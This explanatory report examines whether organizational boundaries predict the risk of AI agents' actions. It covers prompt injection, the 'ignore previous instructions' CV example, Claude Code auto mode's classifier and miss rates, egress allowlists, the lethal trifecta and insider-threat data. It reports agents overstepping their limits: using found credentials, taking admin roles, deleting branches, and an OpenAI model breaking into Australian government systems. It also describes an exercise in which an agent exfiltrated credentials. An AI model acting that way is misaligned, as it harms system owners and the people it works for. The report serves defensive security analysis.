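# Organizational boundaries as a proxy for risk in controlling AI agents

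## What do "inside" and "outside" mean when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as sending email, editing files or running commands. Companies now give agents work that used to require an employee's login, so they need a way to decide which actions need a person's approval. One common approach uses the organizational boundary, the line between the people, accounts and systems an organization counts as its own and everyone else's. A boundary-based control allows, blocks or escalates an action depending on which side of that line it affects. For example, it might let an agent message a colleague but require approval before the agent messages a customer.

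A rule based on organizational boundaries is appealing because software can read the domain of an email address far more easily than it can work out what the email will do. But the rule only helps if knowing whether an action is inside or outside the organization helps predict harm, and that depends first on what "inside" means.

### How an agent acts

NIST, the US standards institute, describes an AI agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. A user states a goal, and the scaffolding, which many developers call a harness, passes it to the model with a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. This loop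 repeats, and nobody fixes the route in advance. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that two routes to the same goal can touch different data and have different effects, and that permission for one need not cover the other.

Most useful tools need a credential, such as a password, a key or a short-lived token. Credentials let the agent use delegated authority, the permissions a person or organization gives it to act for them. A credential shows which account a request comes from, but not whether anyone wanted the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The company's rules may well permit that vendor and that amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent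 to do. An employee would probably recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may reason that renewing serves the task and go ahead.

An agent can also be misled deliberately. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task to the attacker's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given it an instruction through a document that the system was supposed to treat as data.

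Older software can prevent this sort of confusion. A database, for example, can receive a query separately from a user's input, so that it never runs the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next piece of text from everything in the prompt. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. The phrase adapts an old computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that hold valid credentials. This matters for organizational boundaries because a hijacked agent presents the same account and token as an uncompromised one.

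How often injection works depends heavily on the test. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models command-line tasks and planted instructions in files, settings and program output. The attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 percent across models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *INFUSE* also tested both models, and some of its attacks succeeded against every model. Neither test includes the newest models. It seems safest to plan for an agent that an outsider can sometimes steer, without relying heavily on any single rate.

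### Four meanings of "inside"

People who call an agent's action internal may be referring to who is acting, where the content the agent read came from, who receives the output, or who owns the system the agent changes.

When an employee acts, it is usually clear who the actor is. An agent complicates this because the software that acts and the person it acts for can be on different sides of the organization's boundary. A company's customer-service agent, for example, belongs to the company but carries out requests from people outside it. OpenAI advises companies to establish the identity of the agent and the person separately. Companies must also choose which identity the agent acts under. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes identities tied to the human user, to the individual agent, and to a single short-lived task. If the agent borrows an employee's login,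 the logs attribute its actions to the employee, and any permission given to employees also extends to the agent and whoever is steering it.

The origin of content matters because of prompt injection. A stranger's email is plainly outside content, but content can move inside without changing its origin. Once a recruiter saves the doctored CV to a shared drive, it is an internal file that still contains the hidden text. David C repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. An agent would then lose its powerful tools while reading mail from random outsiders. This is a kind of boundary rule, but it applies to what the agent reads and doesn't cover where the output goes.

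Most people who call an action "internal" probably mean that the recipient is inside the organization. Even by that definition, a single task can involve several recipients. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft, and delivers the result to someone outside the organization. If the assistant uses a hosted service to process the records, it discloses them to that service before any report exists, so a rule that inspects only the last email would run too late to prevent that disclosure. Zhou and Zhang treat reading the records, using the hosted service, sharing the draft with the reviewer and releasing the final report as separate decisions, and a valid permission for one doesn't carry over to the next.

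Ownership of the changed system is a separate question, because some of the most consequential things an agent can do, such as editing a payment record or wiping a disk, have no recipient. A control that checks addresses can't catch these actions.

A single action can be inside the organization in some of these four respects and outside in others. Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the company's agent to keep her team informed about a late delivery. The agent reads the supplier's latest email and posts a note for the team in a shipment tracker that a logistics firm owns and runs. The actor is inside, because the company's agent is working for a company employee, and the recipients are inside too. The content came from outside, and the system that changed is outside. A rule against outside recipients would allow the note, while a rule against changing outside systems would stop it, yet either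 could fairly be described as blocking external actions. Neither rule checks where the content came from, which is where the danger would lie if the supplier's email contained an injected instruction.

Whether an action stays inside can't be determined until someone chooses one of the four meanings. Real controls use one of them, often implicitly, and miss whatever that meaning leaves out.

### From perimeters to zero trust

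People in computer security have long argued over the distinction between inside and outside. When organizations began connecting their private networks to the internet, they installed firewalls, which restrict the traffic that may cross between the two. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace doubts about this approach back almost to its beginning. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had built such a gateway at AT&T, described the result as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". Firewalls spread anyway, largely because configuring every machine securely was much harder. The drawback, according to Spencer and Pizio, is that a perimeter groups together everything inside it as similarly valued, trustworthy or risky.

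From 2003 to 2013 the Jericho Forum, a group founded by security chiefs at large corporations, campaigned against this way of thinking. One founder, Paul Simmonds, compared the corporate border to a sieve that keeps out the lumps. In its 2007 "commandments", the Forum called for protection specific to each asset, access based on attributes of the data itself, and levels of trust that vary with the role and the transaction. It still recommended boundary firewalls as basic protection. Google then built something close to this for its own staff. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) argue that a company should assume its internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. On every request to the code-review tool, Google's system checked the engineer's group, the device's standing and the level of trust in both, and the checks were the same in a Google office as in a coffee shop.

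*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into general NIST guidance. "Zero trust" here means that nobody gets access merely for being on the right network. The paper's main criticism of perimeters concerns lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from the first machine or account taken to others inside the same organization. Any checkpoint leaves an "implicit trust zone" behind it, like an airport boarding area where everyone who has passed security counts as trusted. The paper recommends putting checks as close as possible to each resource to shrink this zone.

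Rose and colleagues write that "network location alone does not imply trust", but they still count location as evidence. They list it among the things a policy may consider, along with the state of the device, the time of the request and past behaviour, and the rules can vary with the sensitivity of the data.

Another reason not to apply the lesson directly to agents is that network perimeters mainly governed who could get in, whereas boundary-based controls on agents often govern what may go out. A company could accept everything in the zero-trust literature and still sensibly hold outgoing mail for approval. The literature does undermine the other half of the rule, which lets actions that stay inside proceed without approval. When NIST asked for comments on agent security, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement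 that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

### How to judge a proxy

The organizational boundary is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for what we care about, which is the expected harm of an action. Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. No proxy matches its target perfectly, so an exception doesn't refute one. Four tests are more useful for judging a proxy.

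The rule should be judged by both the share of harmful actions it catches and the share of harmless ones it stops, because a rule that stops everything catches every harmful action. In an invented example, an agent performs 10,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are harmful. A rule that holds every external action catches 15 of the 20, or 75 percent, and also holds 1,000 of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 10 percent. The person approving requests now sees 1,015 of them, of which only about one in 68 is harmful, and it's hard to stay alert at that rate. The 75 percent may also overstate how well the rule works, because it counts harmful actions without measuring how much harm each one does. If one of the five missed actions destroys more value than the other 19 harmful actions combined, the rule has caught less than half of the harm.

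The next test is whether knowing which side of the boundary an action falls on changes the expected harm for someone who already knows how sensitive the data is, how much authority the action uses, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. If external actions do more damage on average only because they can't be reversed, as with a sent email, then a reviewer who already knows that an action is irreversible learns nothing more about its risk from knowing that it is external. The boundary might still be worth using in a company that has never labelled its data, since it is so easy to observe. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives organizational membership roughly this secondary role. It would grant an agent standing permissions on the basis of membership, but for routine tasks, where the stakes are low and the effects are easy to reverse.

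The last test is whether an adversary can move to the unchecked side. Attackers adapt to rules. Someone who learns that outgoing mail waits for approval can write an injection that asks for an internal change, or one that has the agent copy a file to an internal folder the attacker can already read. A catch rate that a company calculates from its past accidents will therefore overstate how well the rule performs against a person who knows about it. The rule's value against attack depends on how much effort the attacker needs to get the same result without crossing the boundary. If that takes almost no effort, the rule may still be good at stopping mistakes, but the company should look elsewhere for protection against attack.

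### Eight actions

A fictional company makes these tests concrete. It is a mid-sized wholesaler with one general-purpose office agent. The agent can use email, the company chat, the staff wiki, the supplier payment records, the production database that runs the company's orders, and a web browser. It can also pass jobs to a second agent that releases code to the company's website. Its credentials are valid for everything below, so each action would succeed if no further control stepped in:

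- (a) email a public brochure to a customer;
- (b) email the customer list to a stranger;
- (c) post a lunch menu in the company chat;
- (d) put the payroll file on the company wiki;
- (e) change a supplier's bank details;
- (f) delete the production database;
- (g) have another agent release unreviewed code;
- (h) open a public web page.

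## Where do today's agent controls draw the line, and what does it stop?

The wholesaler's agent has the credentials for all eight actions, so only the controls around it can prevent any of them. The actions a control prevents depend on what it inspects and which places its designers count as inside the boundary. One well-documented example is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that hands most approval decisions to a second AI model.

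### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, a classifier, itself a language model, makes most of these decisions by reading the proposed action and allowing or blocking it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so the line the classifier draws between "inside" and "outside" now governs a lot of ordinary programming.

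Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions skip the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, run immediately, as do specific commands the user has approved in advance and edits to files inside the project directory. Programmers usually keep project files under version control, which preserves earlier copies, so a person can review an edit later and undo it. A file's location is therefore a proxy for reversibility, and probably quite a good one. All other actions go to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

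The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict is final. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary so it can't influence the verdict, and withholds the output of the agent's tools because injected instructions usually arrive there. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

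A setting called "environment" defines the organizational boundary. It lists, in ordinary prose, the domains, cloud storage, code-hosting accounts and internal services that the classifier should treat as inside. At launch, the default covered only the code repository the user was working in. The current defaults in Anthropic's configuration guide are nearly the same, covering the working directory and the remote copies named in the repository's own settings. The classifier treats any unlisted destination as somewhere data might leak, including the company's other repositories and its own cloud storage, so the default boundary covers a single project rather than the whole organization.

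A company can widen the boundary by listing its own accounts and services. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, because they cause the most common false alarms. Each entry reduces interruptions but also makes the classifier less likely to flag data sent there. If a company lists everything it owns, the control follows the actual organizational boundary. Without any entries, it is stricter and interrupts more often. Claude Code ignores any such list in a repository's own settings files, because the repository's author could otherwise add rules in their own favour.

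An unlisted destination is only one reason for a block. The launch version had more than twenty default rules, several of which covered actions that stay inside the company, such as releasing code to production, switching off logs or changing shared jobs that the agent didn't create. Other rules depended on where content came from. One, reproduced in software developer Simon Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), treats code from an outside repository as untrusted even after the agent has copied it to the user's machine. The same reasoning would apply to the doctored CV on the recruiter's shared drive.

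Some changes since launch have made the boundary matter more. The original rules blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a repository's main branch, which skips the usual review. The classifier now allows this in the repository where the user is working, although it still checks what the change contains. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination has become a "hard deny", which the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for it. A user can lift most other blocks by naming the exact action. The classifier also checks whether changes are going to a public or a private repository. The current rules distinguish between kinds of sensitive data, which a plain inside/outside rule can't do. A private repository may receive confidential material, but being private doesn't make it an acceptable place for passwords or personal data.

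### What auto mode catches and misses

For the launch version, Anthropic measured errors on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent understood the user's goal but did more than the user would have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. The third contained invented attempts to send data out.

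| Test set | Error counted | Quick verdict alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second verdict removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but misses become roughly two and a half to three times as common. That may be sensible for a tool that people would otherwise switch off. If the same rates applied to the invented month of 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the classifier would stop about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, whereas the rule that held every external action caught 15 and held 1,000. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody measured these rates on office work.

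The table's two test sets were built differently, so comparing them doesn't show that auto mode is three times better at the boundary than inside it. Anthropic collected the overeager set from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, whether or not the action was internal. The company's log of such behaviour includes an agent that tried to share a script through an outside code-sharing service. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The attempts to send data out were synthetic, and many were deliberately disguised, which could make them harder to catch than real ones. But synthetic examples often resemble each other in ways that make them easier to catch.

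Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two miss rates, despite the small sample of 52. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent, compared with about 4 to 7 percent for the synthetic set. Differences in how Anthropic built the two sets could explain the gap.

Another explanation comes from Anthropic's account of the misses. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but judging that action requires working out what the user meant. Sending passwords to an unknown address is easier to judge because the data and the destination are mostly enough to go on. If this is right, the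 boundary is useful partly because crossings are easy to recognize, however much harm they do.

Later tests provide similar but inconclusive evidence. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information about its environment, including whether a repository was public. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. They refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The realistic alternative to an imperfect classifier may therefore be human review that misses many more dangerous commands.

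The same announcement describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, the agent was about to shut down processes across some two thousand units of running software. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A boundary-based rule that considered only destinations would have caught the first action but probably not the other two.

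### Egress allowlists and draft-only email

A miss rate of a few percent is easier to accept for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker can try again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. The attackers had developed those attempts against an older model, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the newer models would handle attacks adapted to them. Willison objects more fundamentally to protections that rely on AI, because they don't always give the same answer to the same input. He prefers fixed limits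 on the files and network connections an agent can use.

Egress control is a fixed limit on where data may go from an agent's environment, usually set by an allowlist, a list of approved destinations. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach the network only through a proxy (a program that relays traffic). When the agent or any code it has written tries to open a connection, the proxy allows it only if the destination is on the list. "Inside" here means "on the list", and the list may include outside suppliers and leave out many of the company's own systems.

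In *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer Jason Clinton (2026) calls egress allowlisting the strongest control against prompt injection. He argues that an attacker who has hijacked an agent still needs to get the data out, and can't if the agent can only reach places the company chose. For this to work, all traffic has to pass through a proxy, and nothing in the sandbox may be able to change the proxy's settings. Even then, data can leave through an approved domain, as has happened at Anthropic.

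A strict outer limit can also make the agent more useful. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets the agent read files and limits writing to its workspace. It also blocks network connections by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent, because the agent could do most things within those limits without asking. This is a better argument for letting internal actions proceed than assuming they're harmless, because Anthropic first restricted "internal" to one workspace with no network.

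The clearest evidence for egress control comes from an exercise Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials 24 times.

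Everything in this exercise except the recipient was internal, by most meanings of the word. An employee was using the company's own agent, the instruction came from that employee's keyboard, and the agent read credentials from a file on the employee's machine. Defences that depend on the user's intentions could do little, because the user really had given the instruction. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely egress controls that block the outgoing request whatever its purpose and file restrictions that prevent the agent from reading the credentials.

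The 24 successes came from repeating one prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked but provide little evidence about phishing in general. Of Anthropic's two remedies, only egress control relies on the organizational boundary. The other, restricting access to the credentials, would protect them from misuse by anyone who gained control of the agent, inside or outside the organization. Still, egress control would have stopped the theft even after the employee and the model had both been fooled, which few other controls can do. Auto mode's newer ban on sending secrets out attempts something similar, since a user's request no longer counts as permission. But its classifier must still recognize that a transfer would send secrets out, whereas the egress proxy only has to check an address.

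Email needs a different arrangement, because a company can't list every customer and supplier in advance. For a personal agent that handles email and also uses web search results, Clinton recommends letting it create drafts but never send them outside the company without human review. Administrators can enforce a stricter version by removing the "send" action from the agent's tools.

At the wholesaler, this rule would hold both the brochure (a) and the customer list (b) for review. The reviewer would have to release the brochure and notice what was wrong with the customer list, and people tire of approving things. But the review is well timed, because the message is complete, the address is visible and nothing has been sent. The rule has no effect on the lunch menu (c), the payroll file on the wiki (d), the bank details (e), the deleted database (f) or the unreviewed code (g).

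### Limits on combinations of abilities

All these controls check actions one at a time. Another approach is to check an agent's capabilities before it starts and prohibit certain combinations. Simon Willison (2025) named the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the requested data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

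The trifecta involves the boundary in two senses, since the instructions come from an outsider and the data goes to one. A company doesn't have to close both routes. Willison lists more than a dozen products where researchers found this weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That was probably the easiest capability to give up, because an assistant that can't read its user's documents is not much use, and one that reads nothing written by strangers can't handle email. These fixes are decent evidence that blocking data on its way out is a practical way to stop theft. They also show how easily vendors leave that route open, since they closed it only after someone had reported the problem.

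Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. It needs a person's approval or some other dependable check.

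Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The designer could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove B by giving it no real data, or restrict C by letting it send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. That last option is also Clinton's rule, which suggests that people with different starting points tend to choose the same control.

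The words "change state" make Meta's rule considerably broader than Willison's. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a supplier's email and then alters the supplier's bank details (e). It has read an outsider's text, it has access to sensitive records and it has changed one of them, so it has all three of Meta's properties. An agent limited to these abilities wouldn't have the lethal trifecta, which describes the theft of data, because it couldn't send anything to anyone. It could still be used to steal money, so Meta's version is the better guide for an agent that can change things.

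For internal work, Meta draws the line at the source of data rather than its destination. In its example, a coding agent can access production systems (B) and change them (C) without constant approval. The designer restricts the agent's exposure to untrusted input (A) by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. This control allows powerful internal actions as long as outsiders haven't influenced them, so it depends on trusted authors writing trustworthy text. Meta warns that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

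Clinton offers a broader test. His team asks four questions about every proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?
4. Can the security team observe it, and tell its actions from a user's?

Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do, despite enforced controls, if it made a mistake or were hijacked. For a quick estimate, Clinton multiplies scope by severity. Scope might be one file or the whole organization, and severity ranges from an anomaly to a true incident.

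Only the question about untrusted content depends directly on an inside/outside line. Clinton defines this as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, and lists outside email, the open web and public repositories as examples. If an agent takes in none, he considers the agent-specific risk "near zero" and advises moving quickly. His team gave that answer for an incident-response agent that read only the company's own logs and Slack messages. "Near zero" seems about right for the risk of prompt injection by strangers, but too low for the agent's overall risk. Among the incidents Anthropic logged before launching auto mode, one agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, with no attacker involved. Cases like these would come up under the other three questions,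 so it would be a mistake to skip them after a reassuring answer to the first.

### The case for the boundary

One reason for a company to treat outside actions differently is that the boundary is easy to check. A proxy can compare an address with a list in a fraction of a second, without consulting a model, and it applies the same rule to every request. An administrator can read the list and predict what will happen. Judging whether a deletion matches what a user wanted takes far more information, and auto mode's misses suggest that even a capable model often gets it wrong. A crude rule that works every time can be more useful than a subtle one that fails in difficult cases, especially if the crude rule covers the mistakes that are hardest to repair.

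Disclosure to outsiders is one of those mistakes. If the agent posts a confidential customer list in the wrong company channel, an administrator can delete it, check who opened it and tell those people to keep quiet. Some damage may remain, but the company controls the system and has some authority over its readers. If the agent emails the list to a stranger, the company can do little more than ask for it back. A backup would let the company rebuild a deleted database, though that may be slow and expensive, but it doesn't help once a stranger has read the list.

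Outsiders also have different obligations. Employees usually work under confidentiality terms, and their employer can discipline or dismiss them for abusing what they have seen. A stranger who receives the same file by accident has not agreed to those terms and doesn't risk losing a job. This reason is weaker for outsiders who owe the company confidentiality, such as auditors and lawyers, but it still distinguishes the average colleague from the average stranger.

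An organization that runs an agent on its own database has accepted some chance of damage in return for the benefits. The owners of outside systems never agreed to bear that risk, and they usually gain nothing from the agent's work. After an intrusion into an Australian government service in June 2026, for example, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because models in internal training and evaluation had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

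*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency that runs Australia's national health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. No attacker had misled the model, which was still trying to answer the question.

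Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the models had also reached three other bodies. A model retrieved system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to download survey totals. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

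What followed shows that cleaning up is harder on someone else's system than on a company's own, because the system's owner may have to wait to be told about the breach. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company first contacted the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next afternoon. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement eighteen days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised immediate notification in future (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite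 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

The breach also suggests that reviewers have reason to care whose system an action changes, even when they know the action is easy to undo. Among other things, the model created a small test file on the agency's server. Anyone with access could have deleted the file quickly, and it may have done no damage. Creating it was still an intrusion because the agency hadn't agreed to it. The agency also had to spend days confirming the vulnerability and securing the system. This supports drawing the line by ownership. It gives less support to the more common line based on recipients, because a rule that holds outgoing messages wouldn't have applied to anything the model did.

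A network allowlist that left out the agency's site could have stopped the agent, but the task required it to read public websites, and the block would have covered the published statistics as well as the private files. OpenAI eventually accepted a similar tradeoff, announcing in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). An old copy of a page is often good enough for training, but a company whose agent books freight or answers customers can't replace the outside world with a copy, so it has to decide which outside actions to allow.

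## Does insider-threat research show that insiders do less harm, or more?

Even if outside actions deserve extra caution, a company still needs a reason to let inside ones through unchecked. One possible reason is that insiders do less harm than outsiders. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether this is true of employees, and both sides have used the same series of reports. The answer depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

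### Kinds of insider incident

An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to an organization's systems. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or once had authorized access to use it in a way that harms the organization, whether maliciously or unintentionally. Researchers usually distinguish malicious insiders, negligent insiders and compromised accounts. A malicious insider might take the customer list to a competitor, while a negligent one might email it to the wrong address. A compromised account is a legitimate account that an attacker has taken over. IBM's *What are insider threats?* gives the example of the trading platform Robinhood, where in 2021 an attacker got credentials for customer support systems over the phone and took more than five million customers' email addresses.

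An AI agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files is much like a careless employee. One that obeys a prompt injection is more like a compromised account, although the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Whether an agent can resemble a malicious insider is more contested.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack that uses a stolen login is an insider threat. IBM counts it as one and calls the login's owner a "compromised insider." Verizon, whose annual reports supply many of the numbers in this debate, attributes the attack to an outsider.

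### Verizon's 2008 calculation

Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* covered more than 500 breaches that the telecoms company investigated for clients from 2004 to 2007. It included a "back of the napkin" estimate of the risk from outsiders, insiders and business partners, which multiplied likelihood (the share of breaches that involved each group) by impact (the median number of records compromised).

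| Source | Share of breaches | Median records | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 73% | 30,000 | 21,900 |
| Internal | 18% | 375,000 | 67,500 |
| Partner | 39% | 187,500 | 73,125 |

Each column gives a different ranking. Outsiders were involved in four times as many breaches as insiders, but the median insider breach was more than twelve times as large. Multiplying the number of breaches by their median size puts partners slightly ahead of insiders, and both at more than three times the figure for outsiders. Someone could therefore make insiders look more or less dangerous than outsiders by citing only the size or only the number of breaches.

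The product has several problems, although it looks like the best of these measures because it combines likelihood with impact, as expected harm does. One problem is that the shares add up to 130 percent, because 30 percent of the breaches involved more than one party. Verizon's investigators repeatedly saw outsiders steal a vendor's credentials and use them to enter the victim's systems, and each such breach counted towards both the external and partner totals.

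This matters most for partners, who had the highest figure. In 57 percent of partner breaches, an outsider had taken over the partner's systems or connections and used them to attack the victim. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* no longer counts a partner as an actor in a breach if its systems merely gave an attacker a way in. If those cases are removed and the median stays the same, the partner figure falls from 73,125 to about 31,400, less than half the figure for insiders.

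The use of medians is a bigger problem. Expected harm depends on the mean, which a few enormous breaches can dominate, but the size of those breaches doesn't affect the median. The three products add up to about 162,500 records per breach, or around 81 million across 500 breaches, while Verizon's total was more than 230 million. The calculation therefore leaves out roughly two-thirds of the records, and probably more, since it counts some breaches twice. The table doesn't show which group was responsible for the missing records.

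The number of records compromised is also a poor measure of loss. In the comments on Bejtlich's *Highlights from 2009 Verizon Data Breach Report* (2009), reader A. Thulin points out that a major embezzlement may compromise only one account, while a database break-in can compromise millions of records. Alex Hutton, replying for Verizon's team, explains that investigators usually leave long before a client knows what a breach cost, which can take several quarters. He says the number of records is still informative to readers who keep its limits in mind. That seems fair for comparing thefts of customer data, but the number is much less helpful for comparing a data theft with an altered payment or a wiped disk.

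All the cases came from clients of one firm, Verizon, and more than half involved retailers or food and drink businesses. Verizon acknowledges that a company is more likely to hire investigators after a network intrusion than after losing a laptop, and that insiders are good at hiding what they do. It also agrees that insiders cause most security incidents, broadly defined, but says its own finding applies only to incidents that compromised data. An employee who deleted the production database without copying it, for example, wouldn't appear in the table.

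### The 2009 figures

The next edition, Verizon (2009), reversed the ranking. It covered 90 breaches and 285 million compromised records, more records than in the previous four years combined. InformationWeek's *Verizon Breach Report Challenges Conventional Wisdom* gives the main figures. In the table below, the product column repeats the 2008 calculation with the new numbers, and the last column counts only breaches in which the group acted alone.

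| Source | Share of breaches | Median records | Product | Total records, acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 74% | 37,847 | 28,007 | 266,788,000 |
| Internal | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,330,000 |
| Partner | 32% | 27,000 | 8,640 | 1,509,000 |

Breaches involving several parties accounted for another 15.8 million records. The median insider breach was larger than the median outsider breach, but outsiders acting alone took about 200 times as many records in total as insiders acting alone. The multi-party breaches can't explain this gap, because even if insiders were responsible for every record in them, the insiders' share of the total would be only about 6 percent.

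The totals also show that the medians were misleading. Breaches in this set exposed a mean of about 3.2 million records, more than thirty times the largest median in the table. A few huge thefts by outsiders must account for most of the difference.

Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, welcomed the report as evidence against "the most deeply entrenched urban myth in security history", the belief that insiders are the main threat. William Hugh Murray, a longtime security practitioner, replied that his side had made a claim about risk and had never said that insiders attack more often. He argued that outsiders damage a brand while insiders bring down the business. Bejtlich asked him for documentation. The 2009 totals for stolen records support Bejtlich, but they can't settle Murray's point, because a fraud that bankrupts a company may expose very few records.

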